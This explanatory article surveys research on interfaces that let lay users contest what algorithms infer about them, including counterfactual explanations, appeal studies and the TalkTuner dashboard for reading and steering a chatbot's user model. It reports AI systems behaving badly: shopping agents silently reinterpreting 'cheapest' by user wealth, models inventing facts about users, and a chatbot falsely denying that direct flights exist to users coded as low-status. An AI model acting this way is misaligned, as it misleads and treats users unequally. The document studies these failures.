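# Interfaces that let lay users contest the beliefs, preferences and plans algorithms derive from their input

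## What contesting an algorithm's conclusions means

Many computer systems draw conclusions about the people who use them. A shopping site infers tastes from clicks, a bank's model estimates from a form whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a chatbot with a memory infers facts about its user from their conversations. Contesting such a conclusion means telling the system, or the organisation that runs it, that the conclusion is wrong and ought to change. Contestability is the property of a system that makes this possible. Researchers in human-computer interaction, law, philosophy and computer science study contestability, and much of their work concerns lay users, meaning people who use a system or are affected by it without training in how it works.

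In a hypothetical case, a traveller tells a booking assistant that she needs to get from Leeds to Lisbon on Friday, asks for the cheapest way, and mentions that she is between contracts. From this the assistant derives a belief (she is short of money), a preference (she cares more about price than time) and a plan (she should take a route with two stops). She could contest any one of these on its own, since each can be wrong while the other two are right.

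| Conclusion | How it can be wrong on its own | What puts it right |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: she is short of money | She has savings and simply hates paying much for flights. The cheap route suits her. | A new fact about her |
| Preference: price matters more than time | Money is tight, but on this trip she would pay to arrive sooner. The two-stop route happens to be the only one with seats left. | A different weight on time against price |
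| Plan: the two-stop route | Money is tight and price does come first, but the second stop requires a transit visa that she lacks. | A constraint on routes, with belief and preference left alone |

It matters which of the three she corrects. If she rejects only the route, the assistant will probably find her another slow, cheap one. Even stating her preference outright may not be enough if a mistaken belief lies behind it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports tests of AI agents that shopped for invented users, some wealthy and some on low incomes. Although these users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy users and $128 to the others. The models rarely mentioned weighing anything besides cost. The paper hypothesizes that an agent with a profile of the user interprets "cheapest" relative to what that user can comfortably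 afford.

Beliefs drawn from so little input are often guesses. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as planning a weekend trip or choosing a birthday present. A separate model then judged the 143,616 resulting claims about these people. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims went beyond what the three facts supported. The judge marked a claim as unsupported even if it matched the person's hidden profile, so these figures measure guessing rather than error. Some of the tasks also almost require invention. The rate was 27% for the most concrete task and 59% for the most imaginative, such as describing the user's apartment.

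*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally distinguishes contesting a conclusion because it is false from contesting it because it is unwarranted. Let *y* be the hidden truth about a person (1 or 0), *p(x)* the real probability that *y* = 1 given her features *x*, and *τ* the threshold above which the decision maker acts as if *y* = 1. A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from *y*. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision that applying *τ* to *p(x)* would give, which can happen because the model estimates the probability badly or because the recorded features are wrong.

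Suppose the assistant's threshold is 0.7, and 80% of people who write messages like the traveller's really are short of money. Then the belief that she is short of money is warranted, even if she has savings and it is false. If the true share is only 40%, the belief is unwarranted for everyone who writes such messages, including those who are broke. The scheme works well for beliefs but rather badly for plans, because there is no hidden fact to check a route against.

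### Proposing, challenging and defending

Contesting includes proposing, challenging and defending conclusions. A person proposes a conclusion when she supplies one the system did not reach, as when the traveller says she would take a night train if it saved her a day's leave. She challenges a conclusion when she disputes one the system reached. She defends a conclusion when the system or another person objects to it and she gives reasons for keeping it. For example, the assistant might point out that the direct flight the traveller now wants costs €140 more and that she had asked for the cheapest, or a friend travelling with her might refuse to leave at six in the morning.

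Designers have paid far more attention to challenging and proposing than to defending. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes recommender systems that summarise a user's tastes in ordinary prose, so that she can delete a dislike she never had or add an interest in horror films. Those edits are a challenge and a proposal, but the paper describes no step at which the system defends its summary. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) surveys the literature and notes that it does not typically consider systems contesting humans, even where the human's assumptions about the subject are flawed. This gap matters because the traveller may be wrong about the transit visa, and an assistant that gave way to every objection would then book her a worse trip.

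### Explanations, settings and recourse

A person can contest a conclusion without an explanation of how it came about. Leofante and colleagues point out that a refused loan applicant can object to the refusal whatever the reason for it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) also holds that people can challenge outputs they do not completely understand. Explanations do make for better challenges. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of her career breaks, for example, can show that her employer encouraged them for training. But the explanation doesn't help her contest the refusal if nobody will consider her challenge. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submitters disagreed about what contestability is but agreed that its purpose is to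 protect individuals. Lyons and colleagues argue that it requires, beyond an explanation, a way to lodge a challenge and a process for reviewing the decision.

Adjusting a setting also differs from contesting a conclusion. If the traveller drags a "maximum stops" slider down to one, the two-stop route disappears, but the assistant still treats her as short of money. She has not said that it made a mistake, so it doesn't have to respond to such a claim. For small matters, people often want nothing more. In practice, the line between adjusting and contesting is blurry, and inconsistent terminology makes it harder to draw. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, drew on 222 papers and found that researchers often use terms such as transparency, explainability and scrutability interchangeably while assuming different things about what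 users want. A workable test is whether the person asserts that the system got something wrong and the system then has to take a position on that assertion.

The term most easily confused with contesting is recourse, which means what a person can change about herself to get a different decision next time. It usually takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, such as "with one more internship you would have reached the interview". Freiesleben and colleagues explain the difference in terms of trust. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the decision was correct and tries to change both the facts and the decision, whereas someone contesting it holds that the facts already supported a different decision. For the traveller, recourse would be the advice to book three weeks earlier next time, which doesn't help if the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion about her today.

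Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, draw two further contrasts between recourse and contesting. Recourse is cooperative because both sides take the decision as given, whereas contesting is adversarial, and an institution that fears liability may have reason to hide its errors. The two also require different information. Good recourse advice covers things a person can change, but a strong ground for contesting is often something that should never have counted, such as race or age, which people mostly cannot change. One explanation will therefore seldom serve both purposes.

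Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as the provision of information that a decision subject (the person a decision is about) can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They keep it narrow so that designers can tell which information an individual needs, as opposed to what would justify using the model on a whole population. That is a sensible reason, but the definition leaves out the person's means of replying, and even someone with excellent evidence cannot contest a decision if they have nowhere to send that evidence. With the words "as a basis", Huang and Grote acknowledge that the rest depends on conditions such as legal safeguards. The broader usage, which treats contestability as a property of the organisation as much as of the software, is more useful for judging whether an interface works.

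### One conclusion or the rule behind it

Challenges also vary in scope. Leofante and colleagues distinguish three targets: a single output, the reasoning that led to it, and the model as a whole. In their example, a lender refuses loans to applicants who haven't been continuously employed, which its rules define as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant who took parental leave can object to her refusal or to the step that counted her leave as a career break. Someone, more likely a manager or regulator than the applicant, can also object to applying such a strict definition to anyone. The first two objections are local contestation because they would change one conclusion. The third is global because it would change the rule that produces all of them.

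Local and global challenges need different evidence. An applicant can object to a refusal without knowing the reason, but she needs some understanding of how the model works to dispute its reasoning or the model itself. Success in one kind of challenge does not settle the other. Huang and Grote note that a model may perform equally well across demographic groups and still discriminate against one person, and that it may harm a group without harming every member of it. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), which examines how public defenders in the United States scrutinise AI in court, includes representatives of decision subjects, as well as the subjects themselves, among those who contest.

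Some conclusions are hard to contest locally. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that the topics of a user's conversations shift a language model's advice on unrelated matters. Conversations about luxury travel raised the salary that Llama recommended, and conversations about budget travel or job hunting lowered it. Yet models were poor at inferring users' actual sociodemographic characteristics from the same conversations, and even worse at stating them. If the traveller later asks what salary to request for her next contract, her flight search may lower the answer without producing any stated belief about her that she could reject. Telling the model to ignore user characteristics helped only with political questions, so a remedy would have to change the model.

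### Where the idea came from, and why lay users are a harder case

The older of two lines of work began with personalised software. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) described a user model as any explicit, changing representation that a system holds about an individual, which might include the user's beliefs and preferences. She argued that users should be able to scrutinise it, chiefly so that they feel in control. In her example, a reader called Jane wonders why her personalised newspaper has chosen certain stories. She should be able to look up the value the model holds for, say, her interest in films about Flipper the dolphin, and trace it to the ratings she gave and the films she ordered. Kay's group built a way of storing user models, called accretion, that keeps the sources of each conclusion and how the system interpreted them, so that a reader who sees that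 a conclusion rests on three films ordered for a nephew knows what to correct.

The principle has lasted better than the interfaces. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) applies it to a companion chatbot that remembers its user, but leaves the screen for contesting its memories to future work.

Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017) named contestability as a design principle in *Designing contestability*. They were building a tool that automatically assesses and trains psychotherapists, and they proposed the principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. According to Lyons and colleagues' summary, they recommended testing the model for accuracy, making its output legible through explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace results, training the users, and monitoring the system for systemic problems. A therapist disputing a score for their therapy was thus both an expert and the subject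 of the decision. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, also developed their account of contestability around decision support for experts.

Expertise affects whether people contest an algorithm's conclusions. In *It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018), 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors conducted a mock session, which software scored for qualities such as empathy. The novices seemed willing to accept their scores because the software looked objective, while the experienced counsellors were more likely to question a score that didn't match their own sense of the session. This is a small interview study, and even its novices had more relevant knowledge than a lay user would. But if confidence in their own judgement prompts people to challenge a score, those with no training should be even less likely than the novices to do so.

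Lay users also have trouble finding out how to object. Researchers at the University of Sydney tested an online course called Tutor3, which added or removed passages according to a student's answers in a profile. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* reports that three of the five participants needed help to find the link explaining how the system had adapted the page. A browser fault opened the explanation for another, so only one person found it unaided. An adult with basic computer skills never worked out how to open and change the profile. Five people are too few to give a meaningful percentage, but an earlier version had a larger trial, in which 113 students registered. Of these, 29% explored the adaptation, and 27% of those, about nine students, checked what the system had included or left out.

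Lay users know things about themselves that an algorithm can only guess. The traveller, for example, knows her bank balance and how much she minds a long layover. She is much less likely to know which fares exist, what the visa rules are, or which of her remarks led to which conclusion. She would therefore probably be best at contesting beliefs about herself and worst at contesting plans.

For the traveller to contest a conclusion, the system must first derive it, then show it to her in a form she can recognise as a conclusion, receive her challenge, and finally revise the conclusion or refuse to. How much evidence she needs depends on what she is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which is enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error and start a review, from an overturn standard, which is enough to reverse the decision. Her word that she has savings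 should probably meet both, since the assistant has no better evidence. Her claim about the transit visa should trigger a check, which may show that passengers who stay inside the airport don't need one. The assistant would then be right to keep the route and tell her why. She could accept that or support her objection with a fact the assistant had not considered, such as a change of airport between the two flights.

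## What people need before they can mount a challenge

The traveller can dispute her route by typing a sentence to the assistant, but someone disputing a fine or a refused benefit needs much more. Few researchers have asked such people what they need. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. A third knew little about AI, a third had a technical or related background, and a third worked with AI. The researchers asked them to imagine that their city's algorithm had flagged their home as an illegal holiday rental.

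Amsterdam had designed an algorithm to assess reports from neighbours and rental platforms. It would estimate the probability that the owner of a reported address was breaking the rental rules, and civil servants would then decide whether to investigate. The city had still not deployed it in January 2024, so the researchers wrote the sort of letter an owner might receive. The letter was a first warning that mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by phone. After discussing it, participants read a sheet about the system, with an invented list of the features that had raised their score. For example, the street code had added 3.87, and the fact that the report was anonymous had added 2.5.

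All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of features did not answer that. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." They wanted a justification, which shows that a decision is right under some rule, but got an explanation of how the model had arrived at a number. An owner who reads that the city has no licence on file for her address can send in the licence, but she has nothing to send in if the reason given is her street code.

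Participants wanted different things beyond a reason, depending on the situation they imagined. Owners who had broken the rules would accept the warning if they saw the evidence, and owners with a licence would show their licence. An owner who had never let her home would have to prove that she hadn't, and this was the only situation in which some participants questioned the algorithm itself. Even then, most of those who knew little about AI had no interest in how it worked, because they could not see how they would use the information in an objection. Those who knew more asked about the data because they were thinking about bias and privacy. Only people with experience of fairness in AI wanted to question how the developers had built the model. An interface that starts by explaining how the model works would therefore suit few people, even in this group.

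The participants were unusually capable, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and none faced a real penalty. A few admitted that they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required it, yet some thought of objections to the system only after reading it. The study therefore probably overestimates how much people would contest if they received the letter in everyday life.

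### How people already contest decisions

Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people who had real decisions to dispute but far less power to dispute them. No algorithm made these decisions, but governments and development agencies are building algorithms to allocate housing and similar services. The researchers chose these settings to learn which existing inequities such tools might worsen. In villages near Chennai, in southern India, they spoke with 20 people from Irula communities, an Indigenous group, who had applied for land deeds. They also spoke with officials and with staff of a charity that helped the applicants. Around Boston, they interviewed six people who had sought or received housing assistance, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff.

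Time was the most ordinary obstacle. An Irula family that applied for a deed lost income from missed work and paid for travel and photocopies, and officials might then claim that the application had never arrived. The charity's coordinators learned to keep a copy of every application and to have an officer sign and date it at each follow-up meeting. In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. One woman who had checked on her application regularly for about a decade found on one visit that her name was no longer on the waiting list, and staff told her to reapply.

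Some people were afraid to object. Residents of one Indian village said a council leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. In Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador did not want to appeal because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to bother anyone. She did appeal with a case manager's help, and she won. Afterwards she still couldn't say why the authority had turned her down, and she insisted she would not appeal again.

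Her case suggests that a person can contest a decision without understanding it, as long as someone helping them does, as her case manager did. Helpers also know which facts matter and what to call them. A Boston lawyer explained that tenants often describe circumstances that would support a claim for "reasonable accommodation" without using the phrase, which refers to a legal duty to adjust rules for people with disabilities. Agencies are not supposed to insist on the phrase, but in his experience they may not help without it.

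The researchers found many of their participants through helpers. The charity arranged most of the meetings in India and supplied an interpreter, and recruitment in Boston started with lawyers and case managers. The study probably missed people who won alone or gave up without telling anyone, so it may overstate how much difference a helper makes. Its account of the obstacles is better supported, since officials described some of them too. A deputy director at a housing authority said that few applicants answered letters warning of a possible denial, and wondered whether the letters had reached them.

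Interfaces can be built for people who help others contest a decision. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counselors on an interface for contesting the output of a welfare fraud detection system. According to Gilman's *Code and Consequences* (2026), government agencies around the world have used such systems to wrongly accuse thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their jobs. Schmude's group first analyzed what counselors needed to know, then set requirements for the interface, and finally created and evaluated rough and then detailed designs.

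The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to follow and sensitive to how a client might feel on reading them. Schmude and colleagues found that explanations helped counselors to spot reasons for contesting and to talk with clients, and that conversational explanations let them ask questions as they came up. The counselors differed from the Delft participants who knew little about AI in wanting to explore predictions. A helper who handles many cases has reason to learn how a model behaves, whereas a client with one case mostly wants to know why the decision was made and what to do next, so one screen is unlikely to suit both. These findings don't show whether clients go on to overturn more false accusations.

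### When a counterfactual explanation gives grounds

The explanation that researchers most often propose for lay people is the counterfactual, which describes a small change that would have altered the decision. Huang and Grote list its attractions. It is cheap to compute, nobody has to open up the model to produce it, and even children can reason about what would have happened if things had been different. Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the person's recorded features, *f(x)* the decision, and *d* a measure of the distance between two sets of features. The counterfactual is the *x'* that solves:

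minimise *d(x, x')* subject to *f(x')* ≠ *f(x)*

Suppose that the traveller asks to pay for her flight in instalments, and a lender's model computes this score:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt repayments + months worked in the past year

The score uses income and repayments in hundreds of euros a month, and the lender approves anyone who scores 30 or more. The applicant has an income of €2,000, repayments of €700 and eight months of work. She scores 40 − 21 + 8 = 27, so the lender refuses her. A change to her income, repayments or months of work alone could have brought her to exactly 30. Which of these three changes is nearest depends on the distance measure *d*. It could count €100 or one month as one unit, or it could divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that feature, here €800 for income, €200 for repayments and three months for work.

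| Change that reaches 30 | Distance in plain units | Distance relative to typical differences |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by €150, to €2,150 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| Repayments fall by €100, to €600 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Months worked rise by 3, to 11 | 3 | 1 |

If the distance *d* is the sum of the changes, no combination of changes is nearer than the best single change. The explanation is therefore "you would have been approved if your repayments had been €600" when *d* uses plain units, and "you would have been approved if your income had been €2,150" when it uses relative distances, though both are true of the same model and person.

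Suppose the record is wrong. She paid off a credit card in the spring, and her repayments are now €400. She can spot the mistake from the explanation about repayments, because she knows she already pays less than €600. With the correct figure she would score 40 − 12 + 8 = 36 and get the loan. If she gets the explanation about income instead, she won't see the mistake and will try to find another €150 a month. If the record is right, she learns only how to comply from either explanation.

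Huang and Grote make the same point with a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She might not receive the counterfactual that would reveal the error. They suggest that the bank show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct. This is a much better remedy for wrong data, and it would have helped the traveller however the lender measured distance.

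A counterfactual can also reveal that a model used information it should not have. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant called Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The extra year is the smaller change, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would return only that one. They argue that he should be entitled to rely on the one about race. But somebody has to look for it, and the number of checks grows quickly because characteristics can matter in combination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to release can also leave out the damaging ones.

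Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to mount a challenge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. Learning that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would still have had to show that his disorder explained the result and had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score might not.

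In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he were not vegan. This pattern makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him grounds for a challenge only if he knows all this.

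Freiesleben and colleagues are stricter about what such explanations can prove. They conclude that the explanations, even combined with common sense, establish only that the model is wrong about the applicant's case or a similar one. The traveller might object that €100 of repayments should not separate a refusal from an approval. If two such similar applicants deserve the same answer, the lender has got one of them wrong, but the mistake could be the approval. Another kind of explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That is odd enough to suggest that the model is inaccurate for people somewhat like her, but her own refusal may still be correct.

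They name three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. One is a wrong value in the record, such as the traveller's old credit card. Another is a fact the model left out that would change the result, such as a signed contract that starts on Monday. The last is what they call predictive multiplicity, where other models with equally good support disagree about the person. The traveller can supply a corrected figure or a contract herself, but evidence that models disagree would have to come from the lender or an outside expert, because she cannot train rival models.

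The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Huang and Grote ask what is enough to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what is enough to win one. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave aside disputes about the decision maker's own norms, so they say little that applies to a claim like Kenji's.

Huang and Grote propose making counterfactuals more useful by letting people ask the model their own what-if questions. The traveller could ask whether the lender would have approved her with repayments of €400, and the answer would be yes. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. People may also not know what to ask. Behm knew his diagnosis but might not have connected it with the test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help choose the questions.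 Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test whether people would find their errors within the limit.

An unhelpful explanation may still make people feel better treated. In a crowdsourced study for her dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) found that explanations and appeal mechanisms improved people's perceptions of how fairly a process had informed and treated them. Perceived fairness matters, but it is a poor test of whether an explanation helps people mount a challenge. The traveller might well be satisfied with the advice about her income, and the error would remain.

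Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as one person's challenge to one decision, which fits this work on explanations well. They contrast this with the broader definition of Alfrink and colleagues (2023), in which contestability ensures that a human can intervene, and so protects people against unaccountable and illegitimate decisions as well as mistaken ones. Huang and Grote also assume, for simplicity, that no human has a say in the decision. People in the Delft interviews went beyond these limits. Even some who knew little about AI wanted to dispute whether the city could lawfully use it and whether its output counted as proof, and no counterfactual could settle either question. The narrow definition is enough for deciding what to print in a refusal letter, but a designer who worked from it alone would leave out objections that lay people want to make.

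### Missing a conclusion, or deferring to it

People have to know there is something to contest before any of this can help. The Delft participants had a letter in front of them, but the traveller may never learn that the assistant has classed her as short of money, because it can act on this without telling her. People can also miss a decision that arrives by post, as the Boston waiting list shows.

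Even people who know about a conclusion may go along with it, particularly if it predicts their own behaviour. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They read that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

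In the largest study, with 601 people, 42% to 45% gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when they thought a random process had filled the box. No AI had actually predicted anything. People also defer in this way to human experts. In a separate study with everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice in 27% of cases after an AI prediction, 37% after a human expert's prediction and 11% with no prediction.

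Another study ran for five rounds and revealed the prediction after each one. Some participants were always predicted to take both boxes, and more of them did so as the rounds went on. Those who always received the opposite prediction hardly changed their behaviour. Across the two groups, the accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 51% to 59%, although the system had learned nothing.

If something similar happens outside the laboratory, it would make wrong conclusions harder to contest. A traveller who sees that the assistant expects her to choose the cheapest flight might choose it partly for that reason. Her booking would then look like evidence for the preference, and she could no longer point to a mismatch between the prediction and her choice. This is an extrapolation, because Naito and Shirado gave nobody a chance to dispute a prediction, and the stakes were a few dollars. Giving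 up the dollar is also not clearly a mistake, since some decision theorists defend it on the grounds that a person's choice is evidence of what a good predictor will have foreseen.

Teaching people about AI may not solve the problem. In these studies, people with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the dollar. In the Delft interviews, however, participants who knew more about AI found more to object to. Perhaps knowing about AI gives people both grounds for an objection and some faith in what the technology can do. The experienced counsellors who questioned their software scores in the study by Hirsch and colleagues had a different kind of knowledge, since they knew a lot about counselling.

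### Who should do the work of finding errors

A right to contest can shift the job of finding errors from the organisation that makes them to the people harmed by them. The Delft participants wanted the right, but they agreed that correcting an AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few thought the city should compensate people it had wrongly flagged. The narrow definition of contestability puts this burden on the person subject to the decision. Huang and Grote say that this person has to detect the error, while developers and institutions have to show that the model is reliable overall.

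The burden is also unequal. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 well-off applicants and 100 poor ones, and half of the well-off applicants appeal successfully but only a tenth of the poor ones do. Appeals correct 60 of these errors but create a disparity, because 50 well-off applicants and 90 poor ones remain wrongly refused. These figures are invented, but the work of Karusala and colleagues suggests that people's ability to appeal would differ in this way.

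The usual suggestion is that representatives contest on people's behalf, and there is good evidence that they can do things their clients cannot. When a council leader near Chennai ignored repeated requests to connect families to water, a charity's lawyer suggested he might petition a court or a senior official, and the families got their connection immediately. Helpers can also bring people together. Officials had repeatedly refused benefit cards to a group of women, including one who had no death certificate for her husband because he had disappeared. The women went to the district office together, which drew media attention, and got the cards right away.

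This matters even more where the error lies in a model, because a person can learn very little about a pattern from one refusal. When a Boston lawyer was building a case against an algorithm that landlords used to screen tenants, lawyers worked with housing charities to find people it had rejected, and tested which kinds of application it would accept. A single rejected tenant could hardly have done this. Participants in the Delft study also thought that challenging the algorithm itself would take a group, though an individual should sort out her own case.

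There are too few representatives. The deputy director in Boston said that most legal services for housing concentrated on people at risk of losing a home, which left fewer to help those whose applications had failed. Helpers also struggled to reach people in time. The Indian coordinators could go door to door in villages they knew, but nobody could do that across a city. Clients with a representative still have to find documents and answer questions at a hearing. And if an agency automates its decisions to save money, the charities that deal with its mistakes may end up paying some of the cost.

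So the reply meets only part of the objection, and the organisation should do more of the checking before it acts. One participant told Yurrita and colleagues that the city should contact an owner before sending any warning, explain why the system had flagged her, and discuss whether it was a mistake. If it was, the reviewer should stop the system from flagging her again. Huang and Grote similarly suggest that a bank should confirm an applicant's record. Such checks would catch an outdated debt or a licence the city had failed to record, and demand little of the person concerned. They would do less for an owner who never let her home and cannot prove it. She might still need someone who had seen the algorithm make the same mistake about other people.

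## Reading and changing what a chatbot's network encodes about its user

A person chatting with a language model sees only its replies and may not know that it has drawn conclusions about her. In 2023 Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what she should wear to a formal work event. The reply recommended a suit and addressed her with masculine grammatical forms. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine forms. Portuguese grammar exposed the guess about gender, but a guess about someone's income would rarely be so visible. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) describes how this exchange led Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg to ask what else a chatbot might be guessing.

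In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues in the same group completed TalkTuner, the first full prototype of an interface that lets lay users see and change such guesses. It ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but later work still builds on the method. A stored memory is text that a user can read and delete, but the guesses exist only as patterns of numbers inside the network, so TalkTuner needed one technique to read those numbers and another to change them.

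### From conversations to a reading

To learn which numbers correspond to which kind of user, the developers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. Real ones were scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users of a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. The released data contain between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute. Age has four categories, from child to older adult, while education and status have three each. Gender has two, so TalkTuner could not classify a non-binary user correctly. The developers had dropped a non-binary category after finding that the generated conversations and the classifiers conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

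As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or fragment of a word. In LLaMa2Chat-13B each list has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one attribute from such a list. The developers ran the labelled conversations through the model, recorded the activations *x*, and fitted a set of weights *θ* for each category. The probability that the user belongs to the category is then:

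*p* = *σ*(⟨*x*, *θ*⟩)

Here ⟨*x*, *θ*⟩ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting a probe doesn't alter the chatbot.

Suppose a network has only two activations, and the traveller's remark about being between contracts sets them to *x* = (−1, −1.5). If the weights for high socioeconomic status are *θ* = (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is −0.6 − 1.2 = −1.8. Since *σ*(−1.8) is 0.14, the dashboard would show a 14% chance that she has high status.

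### Why a good reading probe steers badly

To change what the network encodes, TalkTuner added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations while the model wrote its reply:

*x′* = *x* + *Nθ*

This is called steering, and *N* sets its strength. With *N* = 4, the traveller's activations become (1.4, 1.7), the total rises to 2.2, and the probability of high status goes from 14% to 90%, although her messages haven't changed. As the developers increased *N* to steer LLaMa2Chat further towards upper-class status, it recommended increasingly expensive New York apartments and cars.

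The developers found that the probes most accurate at reading an attribute were not the best at steering, so they trained two sets, one for reading and one for steering. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a re-examination of well-known probing studies, describes how the sets differ and gives their accuracies on the synthetic conversations.

| | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the activations | After an added prompt asking about the user | At the end of the user's own message |
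| Accuracy for age | 98% | 96% |
| Accuracy for gender | 94% | 91% |
| Accuracy for education | 96% | 93% |
| Accuracy for socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% |
| More effective for steering | No | Yes |

The positions where the probes are trained may explain this. After a prompt about the user's age, the network is about to state an age, so its activations combine the conversation's evidence about it, which makes this an ideal point to read them. That prompt is absent when the traveller asks about flights, so weights learned after it may have little to do with the activations that shape an ordinary reply. The control probes are trained on activations from the point where that reply begins. Fitting a probe also picks out whatever distinguishes the groups, whether or not it affects what the model writes.

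Steering also exposes a weakness in the dashboard's layout, which treats the four attributes as independent. In the traveller's two-number network, suppose the weights for "older adult" are (1, 0). Before steering, the probability that she is an older adult is *σ*(−1), or 27%. After she sets her status to high, it is *σ*(1.4), or 80%, because the two sets of weights overlap. Correcting the network's belief about her status has also changed its belief about her age, so her next suggestions might include a coach tour for pensioners. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, a survey of ways to interact with a network's internals, note that steering can have unintended effects on unrelated behaviour and works inconsistently on material unlike that used to derive the weights.

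### What people did with the dashboard

TalkTuner placed a panel beside the chat with bars that showed the probability of each category and updated after every turn. A user who disagreed could pin a different category and have the model rewrite its reply. The developers tested three versions of the interface with 19 people, most of them highly educated: an ordinary chat, a chat with the bars, and a chat with both the bars and pinning.

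After six turns, the readings of participants' age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time on average. Eight participants said they were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and 11 enjoyed it and wanted to use it again. Across all turns, the readings were correct 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. If that gap is real, women would have to correct the readings more often.

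The pins let people run small experiments on the chatbot. Participants noticed that it gave women shorter and less detailed answers than men. With socioeconomic status set to low, it denied that direct flights to Hawaii exist. This was false, and a user who believed it would not know she could choose a direct flight. Suggesting cheaper connecting flights by default would have been understandable, since a person with less money may well prefer them.

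The flight example also shows how little a pin can fix. If the network encodes a traveller with savings as poor, she can pin a higher status and get a true answer. If she really is poor, the network's reading is correct and she has nothing to dispute, yet she still gets the false answer unless she pretends to be rich. The fault is the link between status and flight information, which a pin leaves in place for everyone else.

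A pin isn't quite a challenge either, because TalkTuner applied it whether or not it was true and never had to justify its original reading. A pin is therefore closer to the slider for maximum stops than to an objection that somebody has to answer. This is probably acceptable for beliefs about oneself, but it would be a poor design for the traveller's visa.

Some participants found the dashboard uncomfortable. One pointed out that a person with low socioeconomic status might not enjoy having to select "low" by hand. Others worried about their privacy or felt watched. Participants' trust in the chatbot depended on how accurate the readings were, and it often fell when they discovered stereotyped answers. That may be a good outcome, since a chatbot that invents flight schedules deserves less trust. Even so, Weaver quotes a participant as saying that if such a model was always there, they would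 "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

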